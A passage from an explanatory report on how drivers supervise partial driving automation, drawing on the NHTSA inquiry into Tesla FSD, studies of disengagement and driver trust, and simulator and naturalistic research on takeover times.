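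Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles can't be treated as a crash rate. The true number is probably higher, since Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently. Tesla was asked in the July letter for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by weather, so even a complete answer wouldn't give a crash rate for fog. The files are good evidence that alerts can come too late and that some drivers don't make up for it. But because they leave out every driver who noticed the glare and took over in time, they can't be used to work out how often drivers do make up for a late alert.

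### What drivers believe

Psychologists use the term "mental model" for a person's beliefs about what a system does and where it fails. A driver's first mental model comes from what she has read or heard before she drives. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, tested how much that first description matters. They gave each of 51 people one of three accounts of the same cruise control system: a correct one, one that left out the situations the system couldn't handle, or one that added problems that didn't exist. Everyone then drove the same simulated route three times over six weeks.

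The drivers' beliefs about the system started close to what they had read and moved towards how it actually behaved. Trust grew among those who had read a correct description, even though they saw the system fail, because they had expected the failures. It declined among those whose description had left the problems out. Listing the system's limits therefore didn't reduce trust, which is useful to know when writing manuals. But the researchers had put the failures on the route, and every driver met them within a few drives.

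Car owners often don't know the basic limits of their driver assistance systems. *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (McDonald, Carney and McGehee, 2018) reports a survey, sponsored by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, of people who had bought 2016 and 2017 models with driver assistance. A third of the owners with automatic emergency braking didn't realise that it relied on cameras or sensors that dirt, ice or snow could block. Only 21% of those with blind-spot monitoring knew that it couldn't detect vehicles passing at very high speed. Neither feature is driving automation, and buyers may know more now. But drivers who don't know that dirt can block a sensor can't predict how a salt-covered windscreen will affect it.

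Advertising can mislead drivers about where the automation works. According to Krisher, in *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*, NHTSA asked Tesla in May 2024 to revisit its public messages because they conflicted with its manuals. The July 2026 letter lists 15 examples of statements by the company or its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. Several concern the conditions under investigation. Tesla posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk replied to a post about FSD's struggles in fog, rain and direct sun that it "can operate in all conditions".

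"Can operate" may be literally true of a system that stays on in fog, but the driver needs to know whether it works well enough there. A reader could easily take the phrase to mean that it does. The letter contains no evidence that the nine drivers had read any of these posts. The agency has also asked Tesla for its own assessment of how well owners understand the system's limits in poor visibility, and Tesla's answer would be more informative than the posts.

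### Can she learn the limits by using the system?

A defender of the present arrangement can reply that drivers can learn where the automation performs worse by supervising it for a few months, just as they learn how the brakes feel by braking rather than by reading the manual.

Drivers can learn from experience where the automation fails often. If the system drifts wide on the same slip road every morning, a commuter will know about it within a week. Rare, serious failures are harder to learn about this way.

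Suppose the system fails on average once in every 1,000 miles of fog, at random. The chance that a driver sees no failure in m miles is

P(no failure) = e^(−m/1,000)

For 300 miles this comes to 74%, which matches the 74% threshold in the worked example only by coincidence. About three in four drivers will therefore cover 300 foggy miles without trouble and conclude that the car handles fog well.

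A driver who has covered 300 miles in fog without a failure can conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the system fails less than about once in 100 miles of fog. This limit is the failure rate per mile, r, that would still give her a 5% chance of a clean record. Solving e^(−300r) = 0.05 gives r = 0.01, which is ten times the true rate of one in 1,000. To lower the limit to the true rate, she would need about 3,000 foggy miles without a failure. If she drives 15,000 miles a year and 1% of them are in fog, that would take 20 years.

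Crashes are rarer still. At the worked example's rate of 20 per million degraded miles, a driver with 150 foggy miles a year would average more than 300 years between crashes with the automation on. She can learn only from the smaller failures she catches, and only if she is watching closely enough to recognise them.

A driver may also forget limits she has read about. *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira, Petzoldt and colleagues, 2015) followed up the simulator experiment on a real motorway. Fifteen people new to adaptive cruise control drove with it ten times over about two months. Their understanding improved quickly and then levelled off, but limits they had read about and never encountered tended to fade from their mental models. The sample was small, but the result fits the concern that each trouble-free mile in fog makes the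 manual's warning seem less important.

A later AAA Foundation report, *Longer-Term Exposure vs Training* (2022) by Carney, Gaspar and Horrey, compared learning from experience with training. New owners understood their adaptive cruise control better after six months of use, but generally not as well as people who had received good training, so practice seems to be a slower way to learn.

Many drivers' combined experience can reveal patterns that one driver can't detect. At one failure per 1,000 miles, 1,000 people who each drive 300 miles in fog would meet about 300 failures between them. A carmaker that collects data from its fleet could identify the conditions where failures are more common and tell owners, if it records those conditions well enough. Tesla has had trouble consistently identifying its own crashes, which suggests that even a company with a large connected fleet may not record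 them well enough. Owners also compare experiences online, but videos of successful drives through snowstorms are a biased sample, because drivers who switched the automation off when the snow started have no such drive to film.

Some of this ignorance is harmless. If the automation is still safer than the driver in fog, not knowing about its rare failures there does little harm. Her ignorance is dangerous when the system fails often enough to be less safe than she is, but too seldom for her to find out.

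### When an update moves the limits

A driver who has learned where her car's automation performs poorly may have to relearn this after the next software update. Bansal, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied this problem in two 2019 papers on people who work with an AI adviser. Their volunteers played a game in which they inspected products on an assembly line. For each product, a volunteer could accept the machine's recommendation or do the work herself, which was safe but earned nothing. Accepting a wrong recommendation lost more than accepting a correct one earned, so volunteers benefited from learning when the machine was wrong.

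*Beyond Accuracy* varied the machine's "error boundary", its term for the line between cases the machine gets right and cases it gets wrong. With a simple boundary, the machine might be wrong about every product of a certain shape and colour. A more complicated boundary might depend on several combinations of features. With an erratic boundary, the machine was wrong about a given kind of product only some of the time. People did better when the errors were easy to describe and happened reliably, even when the machine's overall accuracy was the same.

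A driver can predict failures more easily when the system's limit is simple, such as "it can't cope with roadworks", than when it is complicated and erratic, such as "it sometimes loses the car ahead when the sun is low, depending on the angle, the dirt on the glass and the colour of the car". One system can therefore be much harder to supervise than another with the same failure rate. A carmaker could help by making the system unavailable in a broad, easily recognised set of conditions, even if it would have worked in some of them.

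*Updates in Human-AI Teams* tested the effect of replacing the adviser with a more accurate one partway through the game. The team could do worse than before the update if the new version made errors where the old one had been right, because people kept trusting it in those cases.

The same thing could happen in a car. Take a year in which the commuter meets 100 stretches of roadworks and 100 of low sun. She has learned that the system is bad at the former and good at the latter, so she switches it off for roadworks and leaves it on in the sun. These numbers are invented:

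| Software | Failures in 100 roadworks | Failures in 100 stretches of low sun | Failures if always on | Failures she meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| After the update | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The update halves the system's failures, which would be a clear improvement in a test of the software alone. But the driver now encounters five failures instead of none, all in conditions where she had good reason to relax.

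Bansal and colleagues proposed a measure called compatibility, which is the share of cases the old version handled correctly that the new version also handles correctly. If the update in the example still handles all 80 of the roadworks that the old software could manage, it is right in 175 of the 180 cases that the old software got right, or 97%. That figure is high, but the other five cases are the failures she meets. The researchers also showed that developers can train a new model to avoid new errors by penalising them more heavily, though this usually lowers overall accuracy somewhat.

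Their game was easier to learn than driving in one important way. The volunteers found out after each decision whether they had been right, and the machine was wrong often enough for them to notice a pattern. A driver might see no failure for months. If an update arrives every three months, she drives fewer than 40 miles in fog on each version, and at one failure per 1,000 miles she has about a 4% chance of seeing one before the next update. But a Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching all the time, so an unexpected failure won't necessarily cause a crash. The harm from an incompatible update will depend on how much her trust in the automation has already reduced her attention.

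Tesla's latest release changes several things at once. On 21 November 2026 the company announced that version 15 of FSD was going out to its first users, with a wide release planned for December. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reprints the release notes. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions but does not break the figure down by weather or light. The notes also list better speed handling in bad weather, and attention monitoring that works with more hats and sunglasses but is less strict in the faster driving profiles.

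If the 25-fold claim held in fog, a system that had failed once in 1,000 miles would now fail once in 25,000, and a driver with 150 foggy miles a year would encounter a failure about once every 167 years. She would be much safer, but she would have almost no chance of learning from experience what the remaining failures look like. The notes could describe them, but they don't list any weather or light in which the new version does worse than the old one.

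## When do drivers actually switch automation on and off?

Owners of Level 2 cars often switch the automation off, usually when nothing dangerous is happening. They do it in snow and at awkward junctions, but also to overtake, enjoy a winding road or keep a passenger calm. Researchers learned this by interviewing owners and putting cameras in their cars. Both methods are better for finding out why a driver switched the automation off than for identifying times when the driver should have but didn't.

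### The reasons drivers give

For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users by video call. All of them had Autopilot, Tesla's standard Level 2 system, and 82% also had FSD Beta, an early version of FSD that drives on city streets as well as motorways. They asked why users disengaged each system and when it disengaged by itself, and reported the reasons that came up at least five times.

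Many drivers took over before the car had done anything wrong. One, turning left across oncoming traffic, could not tell whether the car would accelerate through a gap comfortably and was "just not willing to find out". Another knew a motorway corner where the car's map was wrong, and switched Autopilot off before it and on again afterwards. A limit like that is easy to manage because it is always in the same place. Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some of these interventions may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows what the car would have done without them.

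In bad weather, some drivers switched automation off because they couldn't see the road, but in other cases the car's system reacted first. A driver in Canada said snow covered the cameras until Autopilot abruptly shut down, beeping. Another driver, in heavy rain, waited for one or two warnings, then drove manually until the storm was over. Waiting for a warning works only if it comes in time, and it did not in the poor-visibility crashes that NHTSA is investigating.

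Drivers also kept the automation off on roads they didn't know. One said they might wait a few days before using FSD in a new city, to see what the roads were like. This is sensible because drivers have to catch the system's mistakes, and a driver who knows a junction will notice sooner that the car is in the wrong lane.

Other people's opinions mattered too. One driver turned FSD Beta off after seeing a woman on a corner with her dog. The driver expected the car to miss them both but to take the corner embarrassingly badly. Several drivers had spouses who would not ride with the system on, and one wife had threatened divorce. Such a driver may switch the system off at the right moment, but only because a passenger is frightened.

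In the worked example, tiredness was a reason to switch the automation on, but some of the Tesla users turned FSD Beta off when they were tired because watching it took more effort than driving. They may well have been right to turn it off, since tired drivers also supervise badly.

Drivers sometimes switched automation off for reasons unrelated to how well it drove. Some wanted to accelerate hard from a traffic light, or were late and the car was obeying the speed limit. Autopilot also locks drivers out until they park if they go too fast with it on. To avoid the lockout, one driver switched it off, sped past other cars manually, and then switched it on again, so the rule did not prevent the speeding.

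Some drivers left the automation off for much longer after bad experiences. One stopped using it for about a month after the car braked from 80 mph to about 40 on a motorway that was empty ahead but had traffic behind. Another tried every software update on the same roads and, if the system did something really bad a few times on one section, avoided using it there until the next update.

These drivers are unlikely to be typical. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited them from online communities such as Reddit, Discord and Tesla Motors Club; 91% were men, and 30% were engineers. People who discuss FSD on a forum have probably heard about more of its faults than the average owner. The drivers could also describe only the problems they had noticed, so one who regularly left the automation on in conditions it handled badly might not have reported it.

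### How often control changes hands

Drivers using a hands-free system intervened an average of 9.98 times per drive, and not in response to danger, according to American Press' *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021). MIT researcher Pnina Gershon had expected them to switch the system on when it became available and off when they left the motorway. The newspaper concludes that drivers simply preferred to drive. Nordhoff and De Winter, citing the same research, instead attribute the interventions to manoeuvres that the automation couldn't perform, such as passing a slower car.

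A larger MIT study, led by Lex Fridman, recorded Tesla owners and other volunteers on ordinary trips. Its paper, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, reports that they drove 34.8% of their miles on Autopilot. Rei's Slashdot summary, *MIT Study*, gives the total distance as 323,384 miles. Of the 18,928 disengagements the researchers examined, fewer than half (8,729) involved "tricky situations".

These figures give a rough value for n, the number of handoffs per mile in the crash formula. The drivers covered about 112,500 miles on Autopilot and disengaged it about once every six Autopilot miles. Counting the engagement before each disengagement, there were about 37,900 handoffs, or one for every 8.5 miles driven with or without Autopilot, compared with the one every 20 miles assumed in the worked example.

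At the invented risk of one crash per 100,000 handoffs, switching this often would add about 1.2 crashes per million miles, more than the 0.95 that perfect switching prevented compared with always driving by hand. Either the handoffs that drivers choose to make on a quiet road are much safer than the invented risk implies, or people who switch this often are making their trips more dangerous.

The first explanation seems more likely, but the MIT data can't confirm it. The dataset contains no crashes, but at the invented risk, 37,900 handoffs would lead to only 0.38 handoff crashes on average, with a 68% chance of none. At 95% confidence, the absence of crashes rules out only a risk above about one crash per 12,600 handoffs.

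Drivers also differ greatly in how much they use automation. In *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*, people new to Level 2 had it on more than 70% of the time. The Volvo drivers in Cicchino's paper used theirs far less. The studies measured different things on different roads, so the gap may be due as much to the trips as to the drivers.

### Trust, self-confidence and inertia

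People tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves to do the job, and to take over when they trust themselves more. Nordhoff and De Winter draw this rule for predicting drivers' choices from research on automation since the 1990s by John Lee, Parasuraman, Riley and others.

A driver who follows the rule compares how well she believes she and the automation would each drive, rather than the two crash rates in the crash formula. She will switch correctly only if she is right about which of them is the better driver in the conditions ahead. She is probably right at roadworks. In low sun, she may trust the automation as much as she did on the clear stretch before it, although its crash rate has risen.

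Real drivers may also be slow to act on a change of mind, partly because leaving the automation on requires no action. Inertia, a tendency to stay in the current mode, can be added to the rule by letting the driver's preference follow her beliefs with a delay. Suppose that every minute her preference for automation, P, changes as follows:

P(new) = 0.8 × P(old) + 0.2 × (trust − self-confidence)

She switches the automation off when P falls below zero. The numbers here are invented. At first her trust is 80 out of 100 and her self-confidence is 60, so P is 20. Then the car swerves as she enters a bank of fog, and her trust drops to 50. She now believes she is the better driver, and without inertia she would take over at once.

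| Minutes after the swerve | P if trust stays at 50 | P if trust recovers by 3 points a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| 5 | −0.2 (switches off) | 4.7 |
| 6 | off | 4.8 |

If her trust stays at 50, she switches the automation off after five minutes, which is five miles at 60 mph. If the fog is three miles long, she drives through all of it with the automation on and switches it off two miles after the fog ends. She misuses the automation in the fog and then leaves it off on the clear road, where it would help.

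In the last column, the car drives smoothly after the swerve and her trust recovers a little each minute. For four minutes she still thinks she would drive better than the car, but P never reaches zero and she never switches the automation off, so a camera in the car would record an uneventful drive through fog.

After a driver switches the automation off, she may leave it off out of inertia, or because driving by hand shows her nothing that would restore her trust in it. The driver who gave up the system for a month after the sudden braking was in this position. A software update can give such a driver a reason to try again. Kim (Journal of Safety Research, 2025) similarly links single disengagements to lasting disuse, arguing that unresolved problems can accumulate until a driver stops using the system completely.

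The design of the controls may add to the inertia. In some cars, any steering by the driver switches the automation off, while in others the driver can adjust the steering and the automation stays on. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey in which drivers used to the first type were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations. Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* reports that, among the 1,260 owners surveyed, those whose cars allowed shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would take their hands off the wheel. A driver who has to reactivate the system after every small correction has a reason to put off correcting it, much as Kirlik's volunteers had a reason not to use a slow autopilot. But the survey relied on owners'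 descriptions of what they would do and did not observe their driving.

Trust and self-confidence don't fully explain why the interviewed drivers switched automation on or off. If they did, tired drivers would be more inclined to use automation because they have less confidence in themselves, yet some tired Tesla users turned it off. They seem to have compared the effort of driving with the effort of supervising the car. A driver who turns automation off because her passenger is nervous may trust it as much as before.

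### Switching off by accident

Drivers sometimes switch automation off by accident. Autopilot checks for a driver's hands by sensing small turning forces on the wheel, and a larger force switches off its steering. Some of Nordhoff and De Winter's drivers had pushed too hard while trying to satisfy the check. One described nudging the wheel on a bend, where she needed steering assistance most, and finding that Autopilot was no longer steering.

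*Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022) examined 98 trips by two Autopilot drivers and linked even small steering movements and speed changes to disengagement. Turning the wheel is also a normal way to switch Autopilot off on purpose, so this link doesn't show whether a disengagement was accidental or deliberate. Counts of disengagements don't show this either unless someone reviews the video.

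### What drivers learn in a month

Drivers may get better at switching with experience, but the clearest improvement so far has been in how they deal with the car's reminders to pay attention. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each received about an hour and a half of training and then had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 attention reminders, about one every three miles.

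Autopilot first reminds the driver with a flashing light and a message to turn the wheel slightly. If she doesn't respond, the car adds sounds, then slows down and locks her out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. By the fourth week, drivers triggered the first reminder 26% more often per mile than in the first week, but the rate of escalated alerts had fallen by 64%. Around the first reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the alerts escalated.

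Drivers learned this quickly because the lesson was repeated every few miles, whereas they get no such practice with fog. The reminders were also not very accurate. In about half of the cases with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the first reminder appeared.

Four drivers had 16 lockouts between them, and one of the four had 12. On five of the 16 trips, the driver tried to switch Autopilot back on, in two cases only two seconds after the lockout. These drivers apparently treated the forced disengagement as an inconvenience to undo, even though it was triggered by signs that they weren't supervising the car.

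Attention also fell over time in other studies. Participants in *A multi-method approach* at first watched the road more closely with automation than without it, but after six to eight weeks their attention with automation had fallen on the simpler motorway. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier four-week trial of a Volvo system. In the later part of that trial, drivers using the system were more likely to be looking at and handling something else than when driving by hand.

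Inattention matters for switching because a driver has to see a problem before she can act on it. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2020) studied the moments when drivers choose to take control in *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving*. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* analysed 290 such moments on motorways, none of them critical. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer. Their most frequent glances away were down or towards the centre console for something unrelated to driving, and 22% of those lasted more than two seconds. At 60 mph, a car covers about 54 metres in two seconds.

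### Outside the intended roads and weather

It is much less clear how often drivers use automation where its designers didn't intend it. MIT Technology Review's *Drivers Push Tesla's Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities* (2015) reported that owners were trying Autopilot on country lanes and suburban streets within a week of its release in October 2015. Some posted videos of dangerous moments and near accidents. The videos prove that people did this, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people post videos when something interesting happens.

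*Real-World Use of Automated Driving Systems and Their Consequences* (2020) has a better design. It used a year of recordings from 50 people driving their own cars, and automation was in use during 47 of the 235 safety-critical events (20%). That is fewer than expected if the drivers had automation on for, say, 35% of comparable miles, but far more than expected if they had it on for 8%. Knowing how much they used it still wouldn't show whether the car was on a suitable road.

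Measuring how often drivers use automation on the wrong roads should be fairly easy, because a recorder can log both the car's position and whether the automation is on. Which roads count as wrong would depend on the software, though. FSD Beta extended Tesla's intended roads beyond motorways, so a country lane outside Autopilot's limits could be within FSD's. Use in the wrong weather is harder to measure, because few limits on fog or glare are as definite as the limits on roads.

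Fridman and colleagues suggested that trying Autopilot outside its limits, along with its visible imperfections, helped keep the drivers in their study watchful. Edward Niedermeyer objected in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* that the NTSB had named the lack of firm limits on where Autopilot would operate as a factor in a fatal crash. Both could be right. A driver who tries Autopilot on a country lane will soon learn that it often makes mistakes there, but she may put other people on the road at risk while she learns.

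### Do drivers see trouble coming?

Fridman and colleagues offer the strongest evidence that drivers do. Reviewers judged that the driver had responded in time to every tricky situation. According to Rei's summary, which counts 8,682 situations instead of 8,729, drivers acted in anticipation in 90.6% of them and responded promptly in another 4.5%. No driver responded late or missed the problem, and the remaining 4.9% of situations were classed as "other".

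Niedermeyer doubted that these drivers were typical. The study recruited owners through forums and social networks, and he suspected that Tesla enthusiasts would be on their best behaviour. Volunteers who borrowed a car had passed background checks and received more training than an ordinary buyer. Niedermeyer disclosed that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter and that this had affected his view of the work. The researchers acknowledged that their drivers were technically minded, that the sample lacked high-risk groups such as teenagers, and that problems might appear over a longer period.

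The study's choice of cases is a more serious problem than its choice of drivers. Because it started from disengagements, it misses episodes in which the driver doesn't notice that the sun is blinding the camera, unless the system shuts itself off or she reacts late.

Suppose a driver meets 1,000 stretches of road where she would do better than the automation. She foresees 600 of them and switches the automation off, but leaves it on for the other 400. It copes with 390 of those and fails on 10, and she takes over promptly after nine of the failures and late after one. Of her 610 disengagements, 98% were in anticipation, but she recognised only 60% of the stretches. That is below the 74% threshold from the worked example, so if the stretches are equally long, she would have done better to leave the automation on throughout. The 90.6% in the MIT study therefore can't be compared with that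 threshold.

The sample contained no lapses in about 112,500 Autopilot miles, but the true rate could still be as high as one in 37,500 miles, at 95% confidence. A rate that high would be a dozen times the rate of police-reported crashes in human driving, which is too high to dismiss even though most lapses don't end in a crash.

In the interviews and recordings, many drivers act before something goes wrong because they know particular places and manoeuvres that the system handles badly. These problems are mostly visible or familiar, and the evidence that drivers act early is weakest for problems they can't see.

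In a fairer test, researchers would pick out every stretch of fog, low sun and roadworks in a set of recordings, without looking at what the driver did, and then check whether the automation was on. They wouldn't have to wait for crashes. Fifty owners who each drove 150 miles a year in fog would provide 7,500 foggy miles, enough to estimate how much of that distance they drove with the automation on.

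## How long does a person need to take control back safely?

In simulator experiments, drivers who have stopped watching the road take two to four seconds, on average, to brake or steer after a takeover request. Steadying the car takes longer, about 35 to 40 seconds in one experiment. The slowest drivers take many times as long to respond as the fastest. A safe time budget therefore depends on what counts as having taken over and how many of the slow drivers it has to cover. In the crash formula, both affect k, the risk that each handoff adds.

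### From the alarm to steady steering

Suppose the commuter has a Level 3 car and is reading when it sounds a takeover request because a crashed van is blocking her lane. She has to notice the alarm, look up, and understand the scene, including whether anyone is beside or behind her. Then she has to choose between braking and changing lanes, act, and keep correcting until the car is stable. These steps can overlap. She may grab the wheel while still looking up, or brake to give herself more time to decide where to go.

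Hands on the wheel are easy to detect but are weak evidence of control, because a driver can put them there without knowing where other vehicles are. Researchers often define takeover time as the time until the first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake or turning the wheel past a set threshold. This measure leaves out the last step, steadying the car, and doesn't test whether the driver understood the scene, so it can record a fast takeover for a driver who swerves into an occupied lane after 1.5 seconds.

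At Level 2 there may be no alarm, and then noticing the problem can be the slowest step. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs and then runs the thousandth. Hardly any driver will be ready to brake. The driver may be looking straight at the sign but expects the car to stop, and so realizes too late that it won't. Mode confusion, a false belief about which functions are on, can cause the same delay. Koopman thinks a driver who has mentally tuned out can easily need tens of seconds to work out what is going on, though this is his judgement rather than a measurement.

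### Five seconds or seven?

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues compared two time budgets for taking back control. They put 32 BMW employees, averaging under 28 years old, in a simulated car that drove itself at 120 km/h. They told the volunteers that the system was flawless and gave them an absorbing visual task on a tablet or in the centre console. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved away and revealed an accident in the volunteer's lane, just as the takeover request sounded. Half the volunteers were five seconds from the accident (167 metres) and half were seven seconds from it (233 metres). The next lane was clear, so they could brake or drive round the accident. A comparison group of employees drove the same road by hand, with no alarm.

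| Average result | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Time left after first braking | 2.94 s | 3.90 s |
| Peak acceleration after automation | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

With the extra two seconds, drivers reacted about a second later and had about a second more to carry out the manoeuvre. Peak acceleration, a measure of how hard the tyres had to work to brake and swerve, was two to three times as high after automation as in manual driving, and did not differ significantly between the two automated groups. Only a minority of drivers looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The blind spot was empty, but Gold and colleagues point out that drivers in both groups could have crashed if a car had been there. Three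 people in the five-second group made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

Seven seconds has since become a common time budget in takeover research, according to Liang, Calvert and van Lint's *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025). It was the longer of the two budgets Gold tested, and drivers who had it still handled the car much more roughly than people who had been driving all along, so Gold's results don't support treating seven seconds as enough.

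The experiment was also small, with 28 drivers using automation and 13 driving manually after exclusions, all employees of a carmaker. Each faced the emergency once, in a simulator. The drivers using automation had also been busy with another task while the manual drivers watched the road, so the comparison can't separate the effect of automation from that of distraction.

### How long the steering takes to settle

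In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied the last step in a University of Leeds simulator, using data from 37 experienced drivers. The automation drove at up to 70 mph on a motorway. In one drive it handed control back every six minutes, for a minute at a time, and in the other it did so whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. The transfers analysed involved no emergency, and the driver only had to keep driving.

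Merat and colleagues divided the first minute of manual driving into five-second slices. For the first ten seconds, drivers made few steering corrections and the car hardly drifted in its lane. Then both the corrections and the drifting increased sharply, before settling down after 35 to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues interpret the first ten seconds as a delay before the drivers had really resumed control, although anyone looking only at that period would have thought the handoff had gone perfectly. At 70 mph, a car covers about 310 metres in ten seconds and 1.25 kilometres in forty.

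Drivers did better when the automation switched off on a fixed schedule than when it switched off while they were looking away from the road. With the fixed schedule, they kept their eyes more steadily on the road and made more of the small corrections that keep a car in its lane. When it switched off while they were looking away, they took 15 to 20 seconds to look back towards the road centre, and their gaze kept wandering after that. Because the two conditions differed in both predictability and drivers' attention, the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from each.

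A driver can brake long before her steering has settled, so these results don't mean that she needs 40 seconds' warning of an obstacle. They do suggest that she would struggle to deal with a second problem during that time. The Tesla owners in the MIT study made a handoff about every 8.5 miles, and half of those were takeovers, so at 60 mph they would have taken over about once every 17 minutes. If each takeover brought 40 seconds of unsettled steering, their steering would be unsettled for about 4% of their time on the road. The true figure is probably much lower, because most of them chose when to take over.

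### When nobody is in a hurry

Many handoffs happen with no obstacle ahead. A car that drives itself only on motorways has to hand control back before its exit, and it can announce this minutes ahead. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-urgent handoffs like this with 26 drivers, who either monitored the system or read a newspaper. The newspaper readers responded more slowly, and their times varied more. The requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), so they can't have surprised the drivers much. Even so, the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, as also reported in The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*. At 120 km/h, a car would travel 857 metres during the slowest takeover.

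Some of the slow drivers could surely have gone faster. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite a review in which people without time pressure took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than people under pressure, depending on what else they were doing. So the slowest driver's time of 25.7 seconds doesn't show how quickly that driver could have taken control. Designers still can't assume that everyone will respond promptly to a non-urgent chime.

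The largest collection of takeover times in this literature is a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues (2019). According to Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, it covers the effects of the time budget, other tasks, the form of the alarm and urgency. Liang and colleagues give its range as 0.69 to 19.79 seconds "across 520 takeovers", with a long tail of slow responses. That would be only about four takeovers per study, so the 520 figures are presumably averages for groups of drivers. If so, individual drivers must vary even more than the range implies.

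### Takeovers on real roads

Wang and Zhou collected takeovers from everyday driving rather than from simulator volunteers, who know that something is going to happen. Their dataset, ADAS-TO, holds 16,446 clips from 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the driver assistance disengaged. The cars were fitted with openpilot, driver-assistance software that either controlled the car or recorded while the factory system did. For their main analysis, Wang and Zhou excluded turns, lane changes and stops at lights, which left 6,206 takeovers by people who were following a lane or another car.

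When the driver braked or steered, the first input came before the system disengaged in 65.6% of cases, and the median gap was 0.08 seconds. In many cars, pressing the brake switches the system off, so the gap may be little more than the delay in the electronics. The figure doesn't necessarily mean that drivers often struggle to override the system. The order still matters when someone reads a crash log, because a record that the automation was off at impact doesn't establish that it disengaged before the driver acted.

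Wang and Zhou also measured time-to-collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 takeovers the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

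It would be easy to conclude that taking over makes matters worse, but arithmetic alone can produce much of this pattern. If s is the gap, c the closing speed and b how much harder the driver is braking than the vehicle ahead, time-to-collision changes at the rate

d(TTC)/dt = −1 + sb/c²

A car 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a time-to-collision of 4 seconds. If the car ahead keeps its speed, the driver avoids it by braking at more than c²/2s, or 1.25 m/s², where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. But time-to-collision starts to rise only when sb/c² exceeds 1, where b is the braking rate, and at first that takes more than 2.5 m/s². A driver who brakes at a steady 2 m/s² will not hit the car ahead, but her time-to-collision will fall for another 1.1 seconds, to about 3.9 seconds, before it recovers, so she would count among the 78.5%.

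Wang and Zhou's data show that danger doesn't end when the driver takes control. The median closing conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter were still unresolved after five seconds. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that the data can't show what would have happened if the automation had stayed on.

In a separate review of 749 safety-critical takeovers, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead in 43% of cases. Time-to-collision dropped below two seconds after the takeover in 40% of these rapid approaches. In about 30% of the rapid approaches, a vehicle clearly visible in the video was missing from the car's recorded signals, late to appear in them, or inconsistent with them. The recordings don't show which component was at fault, but a driver in such a car could not have counted on a warning.

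The drivers in ADAS-TO probably know more about driving automation than most owners, because they either belonged to the researchers' own programme around Tampa, Florida, or chose to install openpilot and share their recordings. Some contributed far more clips than others. The most important limit is that the dataset, like the MIT study, starts from disengagements, so it too can miss drivers who should have taken over and didn't. It also lacks the mileage needed to calculate rates, and it can't be used to measure reaction times, because most takeovers had no alarm to measure from.

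### Ten metres at 120 km/h

During China's October 2026 holiday, a driver on the expressway near Anshun was using navigation-assisted driving, a Level 2 function, at 120 km/h. The driver said that the function suddenly cut out about ten metres behind a lorry, leaving no time to brake, and the car ran into the lorry. This is the driver's account, as reported in *碰撞前10米辅助驾驶“消失”，接管窗口再引争议* (黄, 2026), an article on the business news site Yicai that includes no data from the car.

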